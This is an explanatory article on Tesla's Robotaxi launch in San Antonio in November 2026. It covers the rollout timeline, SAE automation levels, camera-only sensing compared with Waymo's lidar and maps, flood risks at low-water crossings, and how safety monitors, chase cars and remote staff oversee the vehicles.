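# Tesla's robotaxi service in San Antonio, Texas

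## What Tesla launched in San Antonio

Tesla, the electric-car company run by Elon Musk, opened its Robotaxi ride-hailing service in San Antonio, Texas, on Monday, 9 November 2026. Passengers book a trip on a phone app, and a Tesla driven by software picks them up. San Antonio was, by the usual count, the eighth city to get the service. Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had already started a limited rollout of driverless rides there in February, according to Axios' *Waymo launches driverless car service in San Antonio* (2026).

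Tesla announced the launch on X, Musk's social network, shortly after midnight the same day, according to CultureMap San Antonio's *Tesla officially rolls out Robotaxi service in San Antonio* (2026). Tesla said rides would be available from 5 a.m., about five hours later, according to Schock's *Tesla Robotaxi startet in San Antonio* (2026), a German summary of a story by the electric-car news site Electrek.

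The car is the Model Y, Tesla's ordinary electric SUV, according to *特斯拉Robotaxi服务落地圣安东尼奥* (2026), a short item on the Chinese technology site DoNews. Local readers might have expected the Cybercab, a two-seater without a steering wheel or pedals that Tesla builds for robotaxi work, because of the headline of CultureMap San Antonio's *Tesla eyes San Antonio for Cybercab launch as robotaxi race heats up* (2026). Tesla put the Cybercab into service in Austin on 3 September. The app there sends either a Cybercab or a Model Y, depending on which cars are free and how many people are travelling, according to Xinhua's *Tesla launches driverless Cybercab service in U.S. Austin* (2026). DoNews names Dallas, not San Antonio, as the next city to get the Cybercab.

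The choice of car affects how someone inside can intervene. A Model Y has a full set of driving controls, so an employee in the driver's seat can drive it. A Cybercab has a stop button that makes the car pull over when it is safe and connects the passenger with Tesla's support staff.

Tesla did not say how many cars it was putting on San Antonio's streets or whether they would carry safety operators, employees who ride along and can stop the car or take over. Fleet size affects how long people wait for a ride. The presence of operators matters more, because a car that drives itself with an employee ready to step in is a much smaller achievement than one that manages alone, even if the two trips feel the same to passengers.

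Two reports from that morning do treat the San Antonio cars as "unsupervised", Tesla's word for rides with no safety operator in the car. DoNews uses the term explicitly. Schock writes that Tesla now reports unsupervised rides in eight cities, and the count reaches eight only if San Antonio is included. Neither report mentions anyone having taken a ride. DoNews labels its item as automatically generated by an AI model, and Schock's article, which draws on Electrek's, was also written with the help of AI tools.

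That evidence is thin, but at least some of the San Antonio cars probably had empty front seats, given Tesla's recent launches. In Miami, in July, Tesla ran the initial rides without safety monitors, according to Basenor's *Tesla Robotaxi Launches in Orlando and Tampa Just 18 Days After Miami* (2026), a blog post from a seller of car accessories. Tesla may have left the front seats empty in only some of the San Antonio cars. When it began such rides in Austin in January 2026, its head of AI mentioned only "a few" vehicles, as Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026) reported.

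### Levels of driving automation

A robotaxi is a car that carries paying passengers while software does the driving. Tesla calls its own service Robotaxi, with a capital R. The definition doesn't specify how much the software can do without help. Engineers classify that on a six-level scale in J3016, a standard published by SAE International, a professional association of vehicle engineers.

| Level | What the software does | What the person must do |
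|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brief emergency help at most | Drive |
| 1 | Steers, or controls speed | Do the rest of the driving and watch the road |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed together | Watch the road the whole time and step in unprompted |
| 3 | Does all the driving in certain conditions | Take over when the car asks |
| 4 | Does all the driving in certain conditions, and reaches a safe stop by itself if something goes wrong | Nothing, as long as those conditions hold |
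| 5 | Does all the driving wherever a human driver could | Nothing |

The levels are easier to understand if we divide driving into three jobs, each of which a person or a machine must do. The first is steering, accelerating and braking. The second is noticing and responding to what happens on the road, such as a cyclist drifting out of a lane or a traffic light that has lost power. The third is providing a fallback when part of the system fails, such as when low sun blinds a camera.

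At level 2 the software moves the car, but a person remains responsible for catching whatever the software misses. Good level 2 software may go for hours without a mistake, but when it does miss something, the car may give no warning. A level 2 car therefore needs a driver who is watching the road, even on a trip where that driver never touches the wheel.

At level 4 the software does all of these jobs, including the fallback. If it meets a fault or a situation it cannot handle, it must bring the car to a safe state without help, for instance by pulling over and stopping. A passenger can sleep through the ride. A level 4 system works only within its operational design domain, SAE's term for the roads, speeds, weather and hours for which the company designed it. Level 5 has no such limit. Tesla and Waymo both keep their cars inside mapped zones, so neither runs a level 5 service.

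Tesla sells its driving software to car owners as Full Self-Driving, or FSD, but that version is level 2. A footnote in Tesla's *Q1 2026 Update* (2026), a report to shareholders, reads "Active driver supervision required; does not make the vehicle autonomous". Robotaxi is harder to classify, because a car with nobody in the front seats lacks the driver it would need to be level 2 in the usual sense. TParts' *Tesla Launches Unmonitored Robotaxi Service in Austin*, a blog post from a parts seller, puts Waymo at level 4 and labels Tesla's service "Supervised L2 (Transitioning)", which is not a level in J3016.

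An SAE level describes what a company designed its system to do, and no examiner awards it. A system designed for level 4 is still level 4 when the company tests it with an employee behind the wheel. A smooth ride with a safety operator aboard is therefore weak evidence that the car could have made the trip alone, since outsiders cannot tell how much the company was relying on the operator.

The operator may sit in either front seat. Tesla calls its own operators "safety monitors". Even when no operator is in the car, a company can use remote assistance, in which office staff see through the car's cameras and help when it gets stuck. Typically, the car stops in front of something it cannot interpret, such as a lane full of traffic cones, and a worker looks at the camera image and tells the car which way around is open. The car then drives itself past. In some systems, the remote worker can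 also steer.

A robotaxi trip has to begin and end inside the service area, or geofence, which the operator publishes on a map. Tesla's San Antonio service area covers about 274 square miles. It includes the airport, but according to Schock the service is not meant to go there.

### How the service reached San Antonio

Time Out (2025) named San Antonio among Tesla's planned robotaxi cities, together with San Francisco and Los Angeles, within days of the first rides in Austin. The San Antonio service opened almost seventeen months later, after Tesla had launched in several other cities.

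- 22 June 2025: Austin, as Condon reported in *Elon Musk launches Tesla robotaxi service in Austin with $4.20 flat fee* (2025).
- 18 April 2026: Dallas and Houston, with small service areas, according to Electrek's *Tesla launches ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston and Dallas with tiny geofences* (2026).
- 3 July 2026: Miami, the first city outside Texas and California, as Juurikas (2026) notes in *Tesla Robotaxi passes 2.4 million paid miles*.
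- 21 July 2026: Orlando and Tampa. Juurikas confirms the month, and Basenor gives the day.
- Between early September and early November 2026: Fort Worth.
- 9 November 2026: San Antonio.

The Fort Worth date is an inference. On 3 September The Texas Tribune (2026) wrote that the service had spread from Austin to five other cities in Texas and Florida, and Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa account for all five. By 5 November the website Not a Tesla App was publishing measurements, which Schock cites, of how much of the Fort Worth map riders could use. Fort Worth must have opened between those dates, unless the Tribune counted it as part of Dallas.

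Counting Fort Worth, San Antonio is the eighth city where Tesla says, or others say on its behalf, that the cars run unsupervised. That count leaves out the San Francisco Bay Area, where Tesla sells rides with a safety driver at the wheel, under a California permit for hired cars with drivers. Tesla included the Bay Area when it described the service as live in seven major metropolitan areas in its shareholder report for the second quarter of 2026, according to Juurikas. With the Bay Area included, San Antonio is the ninth.

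The rollout also fell behind schedule. In January 2026 Tesla told shareholders that Robotaxi would reach seven more cities by the end of June: Dallas, Houston, Phoenix, Miami, Orlando, Tampa and Las Vegas. In April, Electrek (2026) doubted that Tesla would meet that deadline. Dallas and Houston opened in time, and the three Florida cities opened within three weeks after it, a minor delay by industry standards. In July, Phoenix and Las Vegas were still at the "preparations underway" stage, with work remaining such as testing, permits and training firefighters and other first responders.

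Tesla added only Fort Worth and San Antonio in the sixteen weeks from 21 July to 9 November. This does not match DoNews's description of San Antonio as part of a pace of one new city every two weeks, unless that pace had only just begun.

CultureMap San Antonio reported on 28 October that Tesla had named on X its new markets of San Antonio, Las Vegas, Phoenix and Jacksonville, Florida. San Antonio opened first, twelve days after that report. It is unclear whether the other three had opened by early December.

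Las Vegas had the most visible obstacle. Tesla had asked Nevada for permission to run up to 5,000 robotaxis in the city, but the regulator allowed only 10, with a top speed of 45 miles an hour and no airport pickups, according to Popa (2026), in *Tesla asked Nevada for 5,000 Vegas robotaxis and got 10*. For Phoenix, Tesla had at least begun preparing by spring, when it submitted plans for robotaxi-only charging stations in Arizona. Neither San Antonio nor Jacksonville was on the January list of seven cities, but both are in states where Tesla was already running the service, while Las Vegas and Phoenix would each be the first in their state. This probably helps explain why San Antonio launched before two cities that Tesla had promised for June.

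### The first weeks

Evidence from the first weeks is scarce. Schock reported on the opening morning that Robotaxi Tracker, a website that relies on volunteers to count robotaxis, had logged no Tesla robotaxis in San Antonio. The article went online at about 9 a.m. local time, four hours after the service was due to begin. Volunteers can easily miss a handful of cars in an area that size, and few may have been looking early on a Monday. The count of zero would fit a very small fleet or a late start equally well.

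By that afternoon, the local press was treating the service as open. Karlis (2026) wrote in the San Antonio Current article *Tesla Robotaxi begins San Antonio service* that the city now had "another self-driving ride-share service". Waymo had arrived nine months earlier, so this kind of service was no longer very new to the city.

Tesla's published figures are little help in estimating how many people have ridden since the launch. The company reported roughly 2.4 million paid miles to shareholders, but that total combines all its cities and runs only through the end of June, more than four months before the San Antonio service opened. According to Xinhua, Tesla had 420 autonomous vehicles registered in Texas at the start of September, including 45 Cybercabs, but those vehicles can operate in any city in the state.

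The City of San Antonio had published advice for other road users in March. *Driverless Cars Have Come to San Antonio* (2026) covers how to behave around a car when there is no driver to make eye contact with, a problem that also arises with a Tesla whose front seats are empty. But the city wrote the page about Waymo, and it reassures readers that Waymo's cars can see all the way around them using lidar (which measures distance with laser light), radar and cameras, whereas Tesla's cars do not use lidar.

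## How the car drives itself

Tesla's robotaxis detect their surroundings using only cameras. They have no lidar or radar, so the software must locate every pedestrian, curb and traffic cone from video. Like any modern car, they also have satellite positioning and sensors that measure their own speed and motion.

### From camera image to steering

Cameras behind the windshield, in the door pillars, on the front fenders and at the rear cover every side of the car. Many times a second, each camera records how much red, green and blue light reaches each point on its sensor. The cameras don't record distance, so the software has to infer it from how large a familiar object looks, how it shifts in the image as the car moves and where it touches the road.

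A neural network does the inferring, using a very long calculation with adjustable numbers, called parameters, that engineers set by training instead of by hand. The first part, the vision encoder, condenses the images into a description of the scene. Later parts predict what other road users will do and produce a path for the car, which is converted into steering, acceleration and braking. Tesla calls this an "end-to-end driving network" because a single trained system turns camera images into control commands. Until 2024, much of the part that decides how to drive consisted of rules that programmers had written in ordinary code for stop signs, lane changes and so on.

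Tesla trains the network largely on human driving. In outline, a training program feeds it a video clip from a car driven by a person, and the network outputs the path it would take. The program measures how far that path is from the one the person drove, then adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce the difference. After enough clips, the network drives much like those drivers, even in places nobody wrote a rule for.

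Because the system learns by copying human drivers, a hazard that appears in very few clips has very little influence on its parameters. Small errors can also add up until the car is in a situation a competent driver would never get into, and the clips contain no example of how to recover. Developers fill these gaps by simulating driving and searching for rare events. Tesla can run those searches across the millions of cars it has sold.

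The newest version, FSD V15, learns from a wider range of video. *Tesla Rolls Out FSD v15 With a 25x Safety Claim* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tesla trained its vision encoder on millions of internet videos and uses the same encoder in Optimus, its humanoid robot. Most internet video has no steering data, so presumably it teaches the encoder what things look like and how they move, and the clips from cars teach the system to drive. The navigation software also learns from the routes that other Teslas take, but for now only at the start and end of a trip (Nedelea, *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto*).

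All of this has to run on a computer inside the car, because a car cannot wait for a phone signal before it brakes. The Chinese car blog 车界通识 (2026) reports in *FSD v15和Robotaxi是同款系统，无人出租要普及了吗？* that V15 has about 10 billion parameters, up from about 1 billion. At one byte each, they would fill about 10 gigabytes of memory. The robotaxis use Hardware 4, also called AI4, the same computer Tesla fits to its ordinary new cars. Tesla has said that the previous generation, Hardware 3, cannot support unsupervised driving.

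The only visible differences between the robotaxi version of the Model Y and a customer's car are a communications module on the rear window and a washer for the rear camera, according to IT之家's *特斯拉FSD v15早期版本已上路，Robotaxi车队率先搭载* (2026). The washer cleans mud off the lens when there is no one in the car to wipe it.

### Which version the robotaxis run

The robotaxis got V15 well before Tesla's customers did. On an earnings call in July, Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said the fleet was already running early builds. Tesla had planned seven major improvements over V14, and he said the early builds delivered about 40% of the expected gains and met the company's internal targets. Owners were still on V14.3.7 in late August, when one reported that the car had failed to stop at an active railroad crossing and nearly driven into a train, according to Lambert (2026), in *Tesla Full Self-Driving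 likes trains a bit too much*.

The first owners received V15 on 21 November, twelve days after the San Antonio launch, and a wider release was due in December. So the San Antonio cars were probably running software on opening day that no owner had. By the end of the month, the robotaxis and owners' cars at least shared a version number. *FSD 15 ist da* (Schock, 2026) reports Musk's statement that the release going out to owners was also running in the robotaxis.

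It is odd to release safety-critical software to robotaxis before owners' cars, which have a driver who can catch a mistake. But Tesla can keep a few dozen or a few hundred robotaxis on streets it has chosen, watch them closely and withdraw a bad build overnight. IT之家 notes that Tesla had also said it would wait for V15 before moving into many more cities. That may partly explain why it added so few between July and November.

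The robotaxis and owners' cars run such similar software that they differ mainly in who is responsible for a mistake. Owners must still watch the road, and Schock points out that the V15 release notes do not mention autonomous driving. Tesla certified to the state of Texas that its Model Y robotaxis are SAE Level 4, according to Electrek.

Tesla says the new encoder in V15 makes critical interventions, when a driver has to step in to prevent something serious, 25 times less frequent. Nedelea notes that Tesla gives no starting figure. Faisal reports that Electrek has estimated the result at roughly 50,000 miles between critical interventions, which would put the older version at about 2,000.

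A level of reliability that would please an owner can be too low for a taxi fleet with nobody at the wheel. Elluswamy said in July that the robotaxis had covered more than 380,000 miles without safety operators. At one critical intervention every 50,000 miles, a fleet driving that far would meet seven or eight situations in which a human driver would have taken over. This is only a rough guide, because owners take their cars everywhere while the robotaxis stay inside mapped zones. Many of those situations would also end without a crash.

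### What lidar, radar and maps add

Waymo's sixth-generation system has 13 cameras, four lidar units and six radars, according to Potter's *Elon Musk Says Gray Kittens Are Grounding Tesla Robotaxis At Night*. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, also uses all three kinds of sensor.

A lidar unit fires pulses of infrared laser light and times the echoes. Light travels about a foot in a nanosecond, so an echo that returns after 300 nanoseconds came from something about 150 feet away. The unit repeats this in many directions to build a cloud of points showing the shape of everything nearby. A radar does something similar with radio waves. Its picture is much coarser, but it directly measures how fast an object is approaching.

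Waymo also makes a detailed map of each city before starting service there, recording the positions of lanes, curbs, signs and signals. Waymo's cars compare their sensor data with this map. Tesla's cars rely on a much simpler navigation map and use cameras to find the lanes.

| Source of information | Low sun and glare | Darkness | Heavy rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Bright light can wash out part of the image | Objects with little contrast fade into the background | Drops and spray blur the view |
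| Lidar | Little effect | No effect, because it supplies its own light | Drops scatter the pulses, which cuts range and adds false points |
| Radar | No effect | No effect | Little effect |
| Prepared map | No effect | No effect | Still shows the lanes, but not the water on them |

Lidar was once too expensive for most carmakers, but the electric-car maker Rivian says a unit now costs it "a few hundred dollars" per vehicle, according to Potter. Four units at that price would add perhaps $1,000 to $2,000 to a car, although Waymo's may well cost more. The map is a separate expense, since someone has to survey each city and update the survey as roads change.

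### The argument over cameras alone

Musk has opposed lidar for years. In 2019 he called it "a fool's errand" and said anyone relying on it was doomed. Tesla removed radar from its cars in 2021 (Lambert, 2026, *Musk explains why Tesla Robotaxi is not running at night*).

The strongest argument for Tesla's approach is that it can scale. Every car Tesla sells already has the cameras and the computer, so a robotaxi is nearly a standard Model Y, and Tesla doesn't have to survey a new city first. Musk hopes eventually to turn hundreds of thousands of customers' cars into taxis through a software update, according to San Angelo LIVE!'s *Tesla Launches Steering Wheel-Free Cybercabs in Austin* (2026). That plan won't work if the cars turn out to need a sensor they don't have.

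Musk also argues that more sensors can make a car less safe. If the radar detects an obstacle and the camera shows an open road, the software must choose between them, and it may choose wrongly. This was a problem with older car radars, which could mistake an overpass for a stopped vehicle and trigger the brakes. The argument is weaker as a general one, because a camera that misses a dark object will miss it with or without lidar on the car. Removing the lidar to avoid conflicting readings also removes the only sign that the camera missed something.

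Waymo's engineers think the camera-only approach will stall. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, has said that "camera vision setups have a safety curve that flattens out way too early" (quoted by Potter). On this view, more miles and more training bring smaller and smaller gains until the sensors become the limit. *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Waymo has also called the idea of growing a driver-assistance product into a fully self-driving one a "false summit". Both remarks are opinions rather than measurements, and Waymo has its own product to defend.

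Tesla's operating hours are better evidence of how darkness limits its cameras. The Austin service at first ran until midnight, but Tesla later cut it back to 10 p.m. in all its live markets. When Musk extended Austin's hours to 11 p.m. on 3 October 2026, he explained on X why the service didn't yet run later: "Literally trying to avoid grey kittens on grey tarmac in the dark." A grey animal on grey asphalt under a weak streetlight produces almost no contrast in a camera image. Lidar can detect the animal's shape against the flat road by day or night.

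Musk says that cameras see very well in the dark when the AI works from the "photon count", apparently meaning the sensor's raw light readings before they are processed into an image. He may be right that the AI can extract more this way, since raw readings keep detail that ordinary image processing discards. But sixteen months after the first rides in Austin, Tesla was still closing the service before midnight, which suggests it had not solved the problem of seeing in the dark.

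The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is investigating 3.2 million Teslas over crashes that happened in poor visibility while FSD was in use. NHTSA has not yet reached a conclusion. The investigation covers owners' cars, which use the same cameras as the robotaxis.

A camera-only robotaxi could still be safe enough. People drive at night using only their eyes, though not especially well. But Tesla chose cameras when lidar was expensive, and lidar's price has since fallen a long way, so cost is now a fairly weak reason to leave it out of a purpose-built taxi. The argument about the cars already on the road is as strong as ever, since nobody is going to fit lidar to all of them.

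### A flooded crossing

San Antonio has many low-water crossings, where a road dips into a creek bed instead of bridging it. The creek is dry or nearly dry most of the year. After a storm, water runs across the pavement, sometimes within minutes, and about a foot of fast water can float a small car.

A robotaxi traveling at 40 miles an hour needs about 175 feet to stop with firm but comfortable braking, so the software has to recognize water on the road from at least that far away. At that distance, a camera mounted four or five feet above the road views the water at an angle of less than two degrees to the surface, where still water acts mostly as a mirror.

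A Tesla's cameras would therefore record reflected sky where there should be asphalt. In daylight there are plenty of other clues, such as vanishing lane markings, ripples, floating branches, a barrier, a roadside depth gauge, or other cars turning around. At night most of those clues disappear, and black water on black asphalt presents the same problem as the kitten, on a larger scale. Even in good light, the network can only estimate the water's depth from context, such as how much of a signpost is still showing.

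Waymo's lidar also has trouble with flat water, which reflects much of the laser light away from the sensor and leaves a hole in the cloud of points. Wet asphalt can leave a similar hole, while choppy or muddy water returns more light. Radar would detect a car stalled in the crossing, but it can't measure depth either, because radio waves at the frequencies cars use don't penetrate water. Waymo's real advantage is its map. If the map stores the height of the road surface and the lidar can locate the waterline on the banks, the software could in principle calculate the depth by subtracting the road's height from the waterline's. Even without that calculation, a map can mark the crossing as a place to avoid in wet weather.

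On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of a San Antonio road with a 40 mph limit, and the water swept it into Salado Creek, as Navarro and Clayton (2026) reported in *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio*. According to the account Waymo filed with the regulator, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". The sensors had worked, but the software was at fault because on faster roads it could respond to a flooded lane by slowing down without stopping.

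Waymo's first fix, made the same day, was to restrict where its cars could go in risky weather and change their maps, without adding any sensors. By September it had also updated the software to detect floodwater better and react faster to heavy rain, according to CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026). In November, however, several Waymos caused traffic jams in San Francisco because they could not get through flooded streets, and the company paused service there, according to Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026).

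A flooded low crossing is a hard case for both Tesla and Waymo, and lidar helps only modestly. Tesla says V15 should avoid deep standing water, according to Nedelea, but water at a low crossing is usually moving, and Tesla has not explained how the software distinguishes deep water from shallow. Basenor's *Tesla Robotaxi Navigates Flooded Streets Autonomously in Miami* presents a clip of a robotaxi driving through a flooded street without intervention as a success. The Waymo at Salado Creek also drove on through water. The Miami drive may have been a success if the software had good grounds for judging the water shallow, but the clip can't show whether it did.

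### Rain and Tesla's service

Tesla's robotaxis handled rain inconsistently in their early weeks in Austin. Futurism reported that one passenger had to get out partway through a trip because bad weather was coming, and was left standing in a windy field while the app gave "high service demand" as the reason. Moments later, the same party hailed another robotaxi, which took them back to where they had started. Another early ride continued through a downpour. In a post responding to that ride, quoted in Futurism's *Heavy Rain*, Tesla engineer Yun-Ta Tsai said that Austin's streets flood very easily and that teams had done many tests on heavy rain and hydroplaning.

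In February 2026, eight months into the service, Electrek still described it as one that "shuts down in rain". In April Tesla updated the owners' version of FSD to reduce the risk of hydroplaning by using the cameras to estimate how wet the road is. Basenor believes the robotaxis have since gained the same ability. The Miami clip at least suggests that Tesla no longer pulls every car off the road in wet weather. Tesla's rule for San Antonio is unclear.

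Suspending rides is sensible when the cars can't handle a storm, but riders want a taxi most when it is pouring. After Waymo halted service in five cities over flood risk in May, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina who studies automated driving, said pausing was right in the short term. But he told Transport Topics in *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* that a robotaxi service eventually has to work in bad weather "because the world also needs to function in inclement weather".

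### The Cybercab

The Cybercab also relies on cameras. Tesla never intends a person to drive it, and leaving out the steering wheel and pedals saves parts and cabin space. But because no one in the car can take over, Tesla needs another way to handle every situation the software can't.

If a Model Y's software freezes at the edge of a rising creek, a person can still drive the car away, either a safety operator already inside or, if the front seats are empty, an employee who reaches it. A Cybercab has no controls, so it has to free itself or get help from remote assistance, and if both fail, somebody has to tow it. The passenger's stop button doesn't help, because the car has already stopped. *Austin first responders train to handle Tesla Cybercabs as severe weather approaches* (Leh, 2026) reports that Austin's emergency crews trained on the Cybercab in September, shortly before a spell of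 severe weather, because the car poses new tactical challenges for them. Federal regulators are separately examining whether a car without controls may legally carry passengers.

Tesla seems to be allowing for this by giving the Cybercab easier driving. In mid-September it still could not use highways. One Austin rider said that, as a result, a trip that should have taken 10 minutes took 70 (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla Cybercab turns 10-minute Austin trip into 70-minute detour*).

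## Who is watching the car

Every robotaxi company uses people to handle situations its software can't. They may sit in the driver's or passenger seat, follow in another car, or work in an office many miles away. The farther they are from the controls, the fewer kinds of mistakes they can stop.

### The two front seats

A safety operator in the driver's seat has the same mirrors, steering wheel and brake pedal as an ordinary driver, and can override the software at any speed. An alert person takes about a second and a half to notice a hazard and start braking. At 40 miles an hour, the car covers about 88 feet in that time. That reaction is quick enough for mistakes that develop over a few seconds, such as failing to slow for a red light or drifting toward a parked truck, but it may be too slow if the car suddenly swerves.

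The operator also has to pay attention, which gets harder as the software improves. Electrek estimated that V15 needed one critical intervention every 50,000 miles in owners' cars. At that rate, an operator who rode 150 miles a shift would have to step in about once every 330 shifts, or less than once a year, and few people can stay ready for something that rare.

Tesla's operators sit in the driver's seat in the San Francisco Bay Area. Tesla had around 130 cars there at the end of 2025, according to Electrek's *Tesla expands unsupervised ‘Robotaxi’ area in Austin*, although Musk had told investors to expect more than 1,000. In January 2026 Tesla had not yet applied for the California permit required to test cars without safety drivers, according to Transport Topics.

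When the Austin service opened, Tesla put the operator in the passenger seat instead. Hawkins reported in The Verge that these monitors had access to an emergency kill switch. A monitor sees nearly the same road as a driver and can react nearly as fast, but has no pedals and can't easily reach the wheel, so stopping the car is about all they can do. Stopping works if the car is about to run a red light or roll into a pedestrian, but it is the wrong response on a railroad crossing or when the car needs to steer around something. If the software freezes in the middle of an intersection, the monitor has to change seats before driving the car away.

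Electrek dismissed the Austin arrangement as the owners' version of FSD with the supervising driver moved to the front passenger seat. The comparison is fair in that a person was still responsible for catching the software's mistakes, but that person no longer sat at the steering wheel, so Tesla was relying on the software somewhat more than an owner does.

### How the Austin cars lost their monitors

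For the first seven months, Tesla's passengers in Austin rode with a safety monitor. In December 2025 Tesla began testing cars there with nobody inside, and InsideEVs reported that Musk predicted robotaxis without safety drivers in about three weeks. The first passenger rides without a monitor began on 22 January 2026. *Elon Musk Promised Self-Driving Cars For Years* (Levin, 2026) reports that passengers rode alone in these cars, while the Bay Area cars still had a driver at the wheel. Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, wrote that the proportion of cars without monitors would increase over time (Claims Journal, *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin*, 2026).

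According to a press article included in testimony to the Oregon Legislature in February, Tesla had quietly paused rides without a monitor, and no robotaxis appeared to be running without one. Some were back by late March. Electrek estimated from tracking data and social media sightings that four to eight of the 37 to 42 robotaxis in Austin had no monitor, or roughly a tenth to a fifth of the fleet.

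The rest of the fleet seems to have become unsupervised over the summer. On 3 June Tesla said it was rolling out unsupervised cars across the Austin metro area, according to The News International's *Tesla officially rolls out first driverless robotaxis in Austin* (2026). On 22 June, the first anniversary of the service, Sawyer Merritt, who posts news about Tesla on X, wrote that the Austin fleet was now unsupervised. Basenor's *Tesla Austin Robotaxi Fleet Goes Fully Unsupervised at One Year* (2026) repeated the claim based on his post. On 20 August, Bonk (2026) wrote in Engadget's *Tesla's Robotaxi Fleet Might Finally Be Driving Around Austin Unsupervised* only that the fleet appeared to be unsupervised.

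Tesla's mileage also suggests a sharp rise in the number of cars driving without safety operators. As of July, six months after the first such rides, these cars had driven a little over 380,000 miles in total. By September they had reached one million, according to TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait*. Tesla could hardly have added 620,000 miles in about two months without many more of these cars, though some of those miles were probably driven in its newer cities.

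### Chase cars

When the first cars without monitors appeared in January, videos online seemed to show another car following them, according to EVDANCE's *Tesla Begins Unsupervised Robotaxi Service*, a vendor's blog post. Electrek also reported that chase cars had trailed the robotaxis early on, but that by late March Tesla appeared to have switched to monitoring them remotely.

Someone in a chase car sees the robotaxi from behind, along with the traffic around it, but can't see a child stepping out in front of it. They have no brake pedal for the robotaxi, so they can't prevent a crash unless they have a radio-operated stop button. It is unclear whether Tesla gave them one. Even with a button, they would lose time by reacting to the robotaxi's movements rather than to the hazard itself.

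A chase car is much more useful after something has gone wrong. Its crew can reach a stalled robotaxi within a minute or so, help the passengers out, warn other drivers and, if the robotaxi is a Model Y, get in and drive it away. A remote worker can do only some of that.

The method is expensive and makes less business sense than leaving the monitor in the passenger seat, since each robotaxi ties up a second car and at least one employee. It is useful mainly as a short stage of testing, when a company wants to see how the software performs on its own but isn't ready to leave the car unattended. Because Tesla staff may be following in another car, a video of an empty front seat doesn't prove that nobody from the company was nearby.

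### What Tesla's remote staff can do

Much of the public information about Tesla's remote staff is available because of Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts. In February 2026 he sent 14 questions about remote assistance to Tesla, Waymo and five other companies. Tesla answered on 26 March in a letter that the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) has published.

According to Tesla's letter, when a car's software gets stuck or a rider asks for help, the request joins a queue and another program assigns it to a remote worker. Workers can't connect to a car whenever they like. Once connected, they can talk to the rider, send the car guidance or change its path. They can also tell it to creep a short distance forward or backward, lock or unlock its doors, restart a system or head for a different point.

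If none of that works, they can drive the car themselves to move it out of a bad position without waiting for a first responder or a Tesla employee to reach it. Tesla calls this a last resort for rare cases. The worker can take over only when the car is moving at 2 miles an hour or less (elsewhere in the letter, Tesla writes that it must be stationary), and the software then caps its speed at 10 miles an hour. Engadget's *Tesla's robotaxis are reportedly remotely driven by humans, sometimes* notes that staff at Tesla's competitors generally advise the software rather than drive.

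One reason to avoid remote driving is delay. The video takes time to reach the office, and the worker's command takes time to travel back. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey pointed out in its original questions that the worker may be looking at an outdated scene. Markey's staff cite research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. In that time, a car travels nearly 18 feet at 40 miles an hour, but about four and a half feet at 10 miles an hour. The shorter distance is still uncomfortable beside a pedestrian but manageable in an empty lane, so Tesla's speed cap is sensible. Tesla also checks the connection quality before it lets a worker drive, though it gave Markey no figure for the delay.

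A remote worker almost certainly can't prevent a crash at ordinary driving speed. In the system Tesla describes, the worker connects only after the car or the rider requests help, and a car that hasn't detected a pedestrian won't request help to avoid one. Even if a passenger sees the danger and presses for help, the worker needs several seconds to understand the scene. Remote assistance is for cars that have stopped and can't determine how to proceed, such as one blocking a fire station or one at the edge of a San Antonio creek while the water rises. At the creek, the storm may also have weakened the phone signal that the worker depends on.

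The letter leaves some doubt about whether anyone watches the cars continuously. Tesla says its remote assistance staff monitor the request queue and help only when needed. At about the same time, Electrek described Tesla's unsupervised cars as under remote supervision. Markey asked only about remote assistance, so both could be right if Tesla has another team that watches live video. Dallas Innovates' *Tesla Launches Robotaxis in Dallas and Houston* reports that Tesla had previously said human operators drive the cars remotely "as needed" when no monitor is aboard. This is consistent with the letter if they need to do so very rarely.

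Tesla also told Markey how it manages these workers. They must have held a US driver's license for at least three years, keep a clean driving record and pass a drug test before starting. A typical shift includes seven and a half hours of active work, and nobody works more than five days in a row. Tesla logs every remote action and audits a selection of sessions each week. These are reasonable precautions, but Tesla's letter doesn't include any audit results.

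### Waymo's remote staff

Waymo answered the same questions in February. Its staff can send the car suggestions but can't drive it. When the software is uncertain, it sends a question to a pool of workers. One of them replies with information or advice, which the software can use or reject. Waymo told Markey that the exchange usually lasts only seconds.

| | Tesla | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Location of remote staff | Austin and Palo Alto, California | About half in the US, the rest overseas |
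| Driver's license | US license, for at least three years | Overseas staff need a local license, not a US one |
| Direct control of the car | Last resort only, up to 10 mph | None, but staff can prompt the car to move at 2 mph |
| Average one-way delay | No figure | 150 milliseconds in the US, 250 overseas |
| Staff on duty at one time | No figure | About 70, for some 3,000 cars |
| How often staff step in | No figure | No figure |

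The staffing numbers come from Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026), and the 2 mph prompt comes from TechYes (2026), which reproduces a Verge story. The licensing and delay figures for Waymo come from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report on all seven companies' answers.

Waymo has about 43 cars for each worker on duty. Nobody can watch 43 live video feeds properly, so Waymo's statement that its staff don't monitor cars continuously is easy to believe. The ratio also limits how much help the cars can get. If each request took a worker one minute, the average car could get help at most about once every 43 minutes, even if the staff were always busy. Tesla's ratio could be higher or lower. When Markey asked how many people worked at each location, Tesla named the two cities but didn't give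 the numbers.

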